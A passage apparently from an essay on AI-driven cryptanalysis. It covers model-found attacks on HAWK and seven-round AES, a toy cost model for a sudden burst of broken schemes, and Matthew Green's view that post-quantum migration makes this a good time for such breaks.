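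Models from about the same time had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK and a new way to attack seven-round AES. One plausible reason for the difference is that a computer can check a cryptanalytic idea exactly, often on a small example, while testing an idea for training AI models takes expensive experiments with noisy results. If so, AI could speed up cryptanalysis well before it speeds up its own development. But Epoch's test covers only one human invention, and its results may soon be out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

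### A burst of breaks without a jump in AI

AI could cause many cryptographic breaks within a short time, even if its abilities grow smoothly, if attacks on many schemes cost similar amounts to find. Suppose the cost of finding an attack with AI halves every six months, and researchers will spend up to $100,000 on each scheme, about what the HAWK attack cost. If attacks on 5 schemes currently cost $100,000 to $200,000 to find, attacks on 30 more cost $200,000 to $400,000, and attacks on another 10 cost $400,000 to $800,000, then researchers will break 5 schemes in the first half-year, 30 in the second and 10 in the third.

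The effort needed to find flaws could plausibly cluster like this. Human reviewers find the flaws that take them a few months of work, and designers then repair or abandon the schemes. The remaining flaws need somewhat more work than people were willing to do. Once AI can easily do that extra work, it could find many of them at around the same time. The sharp rise in benchmark scores from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is consistent with this, though better programming explains part of it.

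A burst of breaks is therefore weak evidence that AI capability in general has jumped. For the same reason, smooth progress on a general index of AI capability should not reassure cryptographers that sudden breaks are unlikely.

How much harm a burst would do depends partly on its timing. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green's view that this is the best possible time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already replacing its public-key systems and many candidates are still under review. At best, the attacks would remove weak schemes before people depend on them and give users more confidence in the ones that survive. Green makes an exception if AI defeats all the hard problems that public-key encryption relies on, or if we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where secure public-key encryption doesn't exist.
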